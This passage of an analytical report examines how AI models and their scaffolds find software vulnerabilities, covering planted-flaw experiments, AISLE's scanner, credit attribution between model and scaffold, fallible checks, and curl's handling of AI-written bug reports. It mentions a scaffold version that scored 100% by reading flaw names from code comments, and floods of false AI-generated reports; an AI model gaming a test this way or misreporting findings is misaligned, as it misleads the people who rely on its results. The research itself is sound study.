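Each configuration had only one attempt per task, and the percentages leave out attempts that produced no score, which affected some of the Terminus 2 results. A single setting could also change the results substantially: with feedback, GLM-5.1 solved 25.0% when set to reason briefly and 38.3% when set to reason at length. Reaching a branch is also only part of finding a vulnerability. In a separate test, five models searched 11 programs for 12 hours each and found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers could confirm.

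### Nine planted flaws

A scaffold can also do nearly all the work of finding flaws. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a C program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws, including buffer overflows, a use-after-free and a password in the code. They searched it with copies of a very small model (1.2 billion weights).

The full system, which included text patterns for dangerous code, a collection of test inputs written by people, and a sanitizer, found all nine flaws. The researchers then removed the patterns and the prepared inputs, so the model had to write its own. None of its inputs triggered a flaw, and some contained only placeholder text. When the researchers instead counted the lines of code the model cited as suspicious, it had found two of the nine flaws.

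The gap shows that it would be misleading to credit the model with finding the nine flaws. In the full system, the only flaw credited to the model's own reading was the password, which a text search had also found. The result isn't a fair measure of the scaffold either, because Riegler and colleagues had developed the scaffold through five versions against these same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% by reading the names of the flaws from comments in the code. A scaffold fitted this closely to one program may do much worse on another.

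Riegler and colleagues never tried a larger model, so they do not conclude that systems matter more than models. A strong model might have found most of the nine without the prepared parts. The small model's contribution would also be easier to judge if they had run the full system without a language model.

### AISLE's case for the system

Within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort made a stronger claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that the hard thing to copy in AI security is "the system, not the model". Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He argues that finding flaws takes several different steps, and that cheap models are already good enough for many of them. A company that can afford to run a cheap model on every file doesn't have to guess which files to check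 with an expensive one.

Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the functions that contained them, and gave each function to eight small or cheap models. Each model had one request and no tools. All eight found the first flaw, a buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. The second, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, is much subtler. Only one model explained it fully and another partly, even though Fort had prompted them to consider what happens when certain numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw.

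Fort had already found the right function. He acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve alone, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search the same way.

A reader pointed out a further weakness in the FreeBSD result. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired function three times each, 12 of the 18 answers still claimed that it was vulnerable. A model that always reports an overflow will find every real one, so the perfect score is weak evidence of what the models understood. Fort takes the false alarms as further support for his view, since the rest of the system has to catch them. That is a reasonable argument for good filters, but it doesn't show that cheap models have them.

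A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, describes a less favourable test by Semgrep, another company that sells tools for scanning code. Semgrep ran models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Claude Code and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files with the two flaws. None found either flaw, and the models mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function. The essay also cites a test by the security company XBOW, in which Mythos Preview did substantially better than GPT-5.5 when both had only the source code.

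In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the first objection with a simple scanner that doesn't have to be told which function to examine. For every file, the scanner has a cheap model write a short security briefing, sends a second request to look for bugs, and then tries to refute the findings over several more rounds. It can search the code for text but never runs the code. With GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, it found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs and didn't falsely report it in any of three runs on the repaired version.

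The scaffold's effect was clearest on GPT-OSS-20b, an even cheaper model. In Fort's first test, it wrongly flagged the repaired function as vulnerable in all three runs. In the scanner it never did, and it still found the real flaw in two of three runs. The weights were the same, so the improvement came from the scaffold, though three runs are few. The scanner's prompts, which Fort wrote after the flaw was public, also contain worked examples and advice for memory errors in C. This may explain why cheap models succeeded here on a file where the stronger models Semgrep used had failed.

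Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of reports passed its filter, and he examined the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old that he reproduced under AddressSanitizer. The computing for this and all the related tests cost less than $100. The bugs were new discoveries, but Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 reports were wrong or which models the assistants used. If the assistants used strong models, the results don't come from the scanner's cheap model alone.

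The choice of model also mattered within AISLE's scanner. The full-size GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs on a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, while GPT-5.4-nano succeeded in one. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its commercial system. Fort doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

AISLE has since cited public records, counting three officially registered FreeBSD vulnerabilities for itself and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. Fort has also argued in a forum comment that Mythos Preview is not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than much cheaper models. The counts show that AISLE's system finds serious bugs, but not how much its models contributed, because the two companies used different scaffolds and may have searched for very different lengths of time.

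### Which models gain from which help

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, the prompt and map gave the weakest model the largest percentage gain. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo gained far more from the tools than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the scaffolds offered different kinds of help.

A map gives the model facts it would otherwise have to work out. In the badge example, a list of the functions that call the unsafe copy would help a weak model that would otherwise have stopped at the registration form. A strong model would have searched for other callers anyway, so it gains little and has more text to read. A debugger gives no facts until the model queries it, which smaller models struggled to do reliably in Naptime.

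One of Galea Curmi and Wilde's set-ups supports this explanation. In it, the agent received only a small part of a map and a tool for looking up the rest. GPT-5.5 used the tool in all 70 batches of files where it was available. Gemma used it in 6 of 64, and some of those calls were faulty. But being able to use a tool didn't guarantee a benefit. GPT-5.5 found 77.5 flaws with the lookup tool and 91.0 when the scaffold supplied the Trailmark map at the start.

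The starting points also differed. Even with the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 could open any file in Conduit and trace the calls itself, so the map mostly saved effort. GPT-4 Turbo could not do this with Meta's prompt, and Naptime removed that obstacle.

SWE-Test's results contradict the simple rule that stronger models gain more from tools. Feedback added 27 points for Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had solved few tasks without it, but only 5 for Qwen3.8-Max, which had already solved half. Even the weaker of these models could use the checker in Claude Code, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not use Naptime's tools. A tool seems to help most when a model is good enough to use it but not good enough to succeed without it. If so, the value of any particular tool should first rise and then fall as models improve. This explanation is post hoc and based on a few experiments, but researchers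 could test it by running successive models from one family with and without the same tool.

### Why the credit does not add up

If a scaffold's value depends on the model, there is no general way to divide a gain between the scaffold and the model. Naptime's buffer overflow tests, with one attempt each, are a clear example.

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 |
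| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The score rises by 0.70 from the top left to the bottom right. Changing the model first adds 0.01, and then changing the scaffold adds 0.69. In the other order, the scaffold adds 0.03 and the model adds 0.67. As in the memory corruption tests, the model's share of the gain depends on the order, and here it is either almost none or almost all.

A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages each component's contribution over the possible orders. The model then gets (0.01 + 0.67)/2 = 0.34 and the scaffold gets (0.69 + 0.03)/2 = 0.36. These shares add up to 0.70, but the new model alone adds 0.01 and the new scaffold alone adds 0.03. The remaining 0.66 appears only when both are present, and averaging gives half of it to each, a split that doesn't follow from the measurements.

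The shares also change when the calculation includes another improvement. With 20 attempts per test instead of one, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without Naptime and 0.21 with it, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 and 1.00. The total rise, from GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's prompt and one attempt to GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime and 20 attempts, is 0.99. Averaged over the six possible orders of adding the three improvements, the model accounts for 0.38 of that rise, the scaffold for 0.395 and the extra attempts for 0.215. The model's share falls from 49% to 38%.

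Two parts of a scaffold can depend on each other in the same way. In SWE-Test, GLM-5.1 solved 1.7% of the tasks in Terminus 2 without feedback. The rate stayed at 1.7% when feedback was added in Terminus 2, and also when the model was moved to Claude Code without feedback. Both changes together raised it to 23.3%, a gain that testing each change separately would have missed.

More specific questions do have definite answers, but each answer applies only to a particular starting point. A team that already uses Naptime and is considering GPT-4 Turbo can expect the 0.67 gain, while a team that can only run GPT-3.5 Turbo can expect a gain of 0.03 from adopting Naptime.

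### What a good experiment would hold fixed

The smallest useful experiment tests two models with each of two scaffolds, on the same program and under the same limits, and reports all four scores. The token budget needs particular care because Galea Curmi and Wilde's results for GLM-5.1 show how a difference in token use can look like an effect of the prompt. As a further control, they propose giving some agents extra text as long as the map but without its information.

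Every combination should also be checked the same way, so Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest a fixed outside judge instead of letting each model review its own reports. For memory errors, a sanitizer can do most of this checking. Researchers should develop the scaffolds on programs that aren't in the test, and spend similar effort adapting them to each model.

The number of runs matters just as much. GPT-5.5's totals on Conduit typically varied by about 12 flaws from run to run. A tester would need nearly 30 runs with each prompt to distinguish a true gain of 6.5 flaws from chance with a margin of two standard errors, which would cost roughly $3,000 per prompt at about $100 a run. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested many set-ups and could afford only two runs of each, but a study of one model with two prompts could afford 30 runs per prompt.

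## When the check is weak or missing

Some security flaws leave a program running normally, so a sanitizer reports nothing. Examples are a login page that admits the wrong person, a file with the wrong permissions, and an encryption library that accepts a forged certificate. Such flaws help to separate the two readings of the verifiability thesis, because generate-and-check can no longer filter out wrong candidates, while the model keeps any judgement it learned in training.

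### The arithmetic of a fallible check

People looking for these flaws usually have an imperfect check, such as a second model that reads each report. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate reports describes a real vulnerability, and the check accepts 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 90 of the 100 real ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 accepted reports are real, even though the check classifies about 95% of all candidates correctly.

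With ten times as many candidates, the check accepts 5,850 reports, of which 900 are real. That is still 15%.

Stopping at the first accepted candidate has worse consequences. The check accepts about one candidate in 17, while only one in 100 is real, so the search usually ends early with a false result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general formula. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are real, *t* the share of real ones that the check accepts, and *f* the share of false ones that it accepts. A candidate is both real and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After up to *N* candidates, the chance of ending with a real one is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), which never exceeds *a*/*s*.

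| Candidates, *N* | At least one is real | The check accepts at least one | The search ends with a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 45.3% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 95.1% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.8% | 15.3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 15.4% |

With a perfect check, raising *p* tenfold helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts. With a fallible check, it also raises the share of accepted reports that are real, which more attempts can't do. If the check accepts 5% of false reports, training that raises *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 increases this share from 15% to 67%. Without that training, a check that accepted only 0.5% of false reports would increase it to 65%.

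A fallible check can also do harm by rejecting good results. Iyengar analysed an agent that repairs software faults, with a language model judging its repairs. When the agent had only one attempt per fault, discarding repairs that the judge rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were correct.

### The limits of resampling

Most studies of repeated sampling assume an accurate check, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025). In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured what happens without one by having models write short programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' ordinary tests as the check and much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were correct. One task was to pick the positive numbers out of a list.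 A faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. If a single attempt by a strong model is more likely to be correct than a weak model's passing program, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it gets. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

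Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for each correct program and deducted up to eight for each wrong program that passed. With a deduction of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no deduction for the attempts themselves. More attempts lowered the score because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and the programs that passed after that came from harder tasks, where they were more likely to be wrong. When the deduction was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

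These results have limits. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and for some models the share of wrong programs rose only slowly. Each programming task also called for a single answer, whereas a bug hunter can submit several reports on one program. But if the bug hunter sends every accepted report to someone else, that person has to weed out the false ones.

Iyengar later found that wrong programs from a stronger model passed HumanEval's ordinary tests more often. The pass rate was 31% for wrong programs by GPT-4o and 1.5% for those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. This is compatible with the earlier finding because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 90%. With those pass rates, about 22% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's. If the same holds for bug reports,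 better models will send fewer false reports, but the remaining ones will be harder to recognise.

Weak checks also affect training. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that in mathematics, an accepted answer is more likely to be false if the model needed many attempts to get one accepted. Human experts found this pattern when they rechecked accepted answers, and AI judges underestimated the errors. With the rates above, if only 1 candidate in 1,000 were real, just 2% of accepted reports would be real. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models with imperfect checks can't produce good enough data to train competitive reasoning models.

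Whether training can overcome a weak check depends on the kind of mistakes the check makes. After the check, 15% of the accepted reports are real, compared with 1% before. If the mistakes are random, a model that learned to reproduce the accepted reports would start the next round at 15%, and after the same check 77% of its accepted reports would be real. Repeated attempts with fixed weights never gain in this way. But if the check always accepts the same kind of false report, the model learns to write that kind, and the share of accepted reports that are real falls slightly in the next round, to 14%.

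### Logic and cryptography flaws

Carlini and colleagues define a logic bug as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. They focused on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, and write that they lose their near-perfect validation with logic bugs. Because they mostly looked for memory errors, finding far more of them would not show that logic bugs are harder for the model.

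Mythos Preview nevertheless found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, including some that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. One critical flaw, which let an attacker bypass certificate authentication, became public on the day of Anthropic's post. In web applications, the model found ways to gain administrator access without logging in, get into accounts without the password or two-factor code, and delete data remotely. It also found that the Linux kernel deliberately reveals a memory address, which undermines the random memory placement meant to hinder attackers.

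Carlini and colleagues write that the model reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For instance, it can identify that a login function should admit only authorised users. Their examples show that the model can find serious logic bugs, but the paper gives neither a count of confirmed logic bugs nor a false-report rate for them. When it was published, developers had not yet fixed any of the web flaws the team had reported.

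Anthropic's best-known figure on accuracy doesn't fill this gap. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed with its severity rating exactly in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. But Carlini and colleagues don't separate memory errors from logic bugs, and they send contractors the most severe findings. The 89% also measures agreement on severity, not the share of reports that describe a real vulnerability.

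### What curl's maintainers received

The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, have kept unusually open records of the reports they receive. They confirmed more than 15% of submissions in the early years of paying for vulnerability reports. In 2025, the rate fell below 5%, according to posts by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, including *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg blamed a flood of false reports written by AI, along with poorer work from people misled by AI.

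LWN, a news site, describes Stenberg's attempts to stop poor AI-generated reports. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026) reports that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. AI could still be useful when people used it carefully. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

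The situation changed within weeks. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that junk reports had not been a problem since March, although almost every report now involved AI. According to a summary of the post, the share of reports confirmed had returned to about 15 to 16%. Reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, at more than one a day.

Ending the payments probably discouraged careless reporters, but that can't fully explain the change. Fewer junk reports would have raised the confirmed rate without adding real findings. The project was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities per month, because it received twice as many reports and confirmed them at three or more times the earlier rate. Better models, better scaffolds and more skilled users could all have contributed, and curl's records don't separate their effects.

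By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, estimates that a memory-safe language, which is designed to rule out memory errors, would probably have prevented only 14 of them. The other 67 were therefore mostly flaws that AddressSanitizer isn't built to catch. This proportion wouldn't hold for all software, because decades of fuzzing had presumably already removed many of curl's memory errors. But the curl results are good evidence that people using AI can find many vulnerabilities without relying on crashes.

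The same post describes a test of Anthropic's own scanning service, which sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, each with a file or script to reproduce it. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so only 9% were false as bug reports, although 89% were false as vulnerability reports. The verdict on 80% of them was "just a bug", compared with about 43% of curl's reports earlier in the year. The attached reproductions probably helped to remove false claims about how curl behaves, but they couldn't establish whether that behaviour matters for security.

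These results look much worse than the 89% agreement on severity in Anthropic's own review. The service had rated 44 findings as low severity and one as medium, and the maintainers agreed exactly with four of these 45 ratings. But almost all the disagreements were by one step, from low to no vulnerability or, in one case, from medium to low. Disagreement is likely to be greatest at the boundary between low severity and no vulnerability, whereas the contractors had reviewed the most severe findings. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability.

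A maintainer's verdict is therefore also a fallible check, or at least a changeable one. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug, according to his weekly email of April 18.

### Building a check for a web flaw

When a flaw causes no crash, testers can sometimes set up another clear sign that an agent has exploited it. Suppose the conference from the badge example has a website where guests see their own registration. A tester creates two guest accounts, hides a long random string in the private notes of one, and gives the agent the password to the other. The agent has no realistic chance of guessing the string, so if it submits the string, it has probably read something the site should have kept from it. The flag in a capture-the-flag task works the same way.

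This check covers only the rule the tester had in mind. It misses an attack that deletes the other guest's registration without reading it, and one that reads payment records where nobody hid a text. It can also accept a false result if the agent finds the text in a log file that exists only on the tester's machine, or if the site shows guests' notes to everyone on purpose.

Testers can compare the state of the system before and after an attack to catch changes as well as leaks. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, built such checks for publicly known flaws. In their system, a language model reads a flaw's public description and predicts the effects of a successful attack, such as a crash or a surge in processor use. The model then sets up the vulnerable software, writes the attack and generates tests for those effects. The system reproduced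 71 of 102 known flaws, though people had to step in for some of them and check some effects by hand.

An undiscovered flaw has no public description to show what effects to look for, so someone must first state what the software should never allow. Some of these rules are easy to test. A tester can change a certificate so that its signature no longer matches, and see whether a cryptography library still accepts it. But a library that generates predictable secret keys may pass every such test, because the keys look normal and work correctly.

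An agent can write tests of this kind itself, so a flaw that no sanitizer can detect can still sometimes be checked. If the agent suspects that a login page can be bypassed, it can try to log in without the password and easily see whether it succeeded. Carlini and colleagues' agents could run the software they examined, so they may have found some of the logic bugs by searching with checks they improvised.

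### What could explain success without a ready-made check

A second model acting as reviewer can explain a low false-report rate but not the discoveries themselves, since a reviewer only removes reports. The value of extra reviewers depends on whether they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, if two unrelated checks with the same error rates both had to accept a report, 77% of accepted reports would be real. But AI reviewers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight AI judges on a set of mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges.

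Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on these problems. It raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on a set of science questions, nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that some models in security also discard many correct reports when they review their own work.

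General code understanding could account for the discoveries. Text about software explains what login functions, permissions and certificates are for, so a model can learn the intended behaviour without practising against a check, and could then notice code that departs from that behaviour. Cyber-Zero's gains from simulated runs showed that a model can learn some security skills without such practice.

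The remaining candidate is transfer from training on tasks that can be checked. A model that practises repairing programs until their tests pass may learn to trace data carefully and question its assumptions, which is equally useful when examining a login page.

Older and newer results suggest that the judgement in models' weights has improved, whatever the cause. Mozilla gave up its early read-only audits because of false reports, but some models in Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had false-report rates of about 6% without running the program, mostly on flaws that a sanitizer wouldn't catch. The comparison is only suggestive because the programs and scaffolds differed, and the newer scaffold included a review stage.

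A better test would use logic flaws that developers fixed after the models' training ended, each paired with the repaired code. The models would have to say which versions are vulnerable, and the repaired versions would reveal any model that flags everything. In the basic version, each model would make one attempt, without running anything or having a reviewer. Researchers could give the test to the two copies of one model proposed earlier, only one of which has practiced on checked programming tasks, and change one condition at a time.

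| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Transfer from checked training | The copy that practised distinguishes flawed from repaired code better, even when it can only read |
| General code understanding from text | Both copies do about equally well when they can only read |
| A second model as reviewer | Adding the reviewer removes many false alarms and few correct reports |
| Tests that the agent improvises | Scores rise sharply once the agent may run the program |

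More than one of these results could occur, because the explanations are compatible. If the copy that practised improves only when it can run the program, training has probably made it better at testing suspected vulnerabilities, but not at judging code by reading it.

Outside researchers can already test how well models review vulnerability reports, because curl publishes the reports from Anthropic's scan along with its maintainers' verdicts. They could have different models judge the 45 reports, then check whether the models make the same mistakes and whether they mistake ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities as often as the scanner did.
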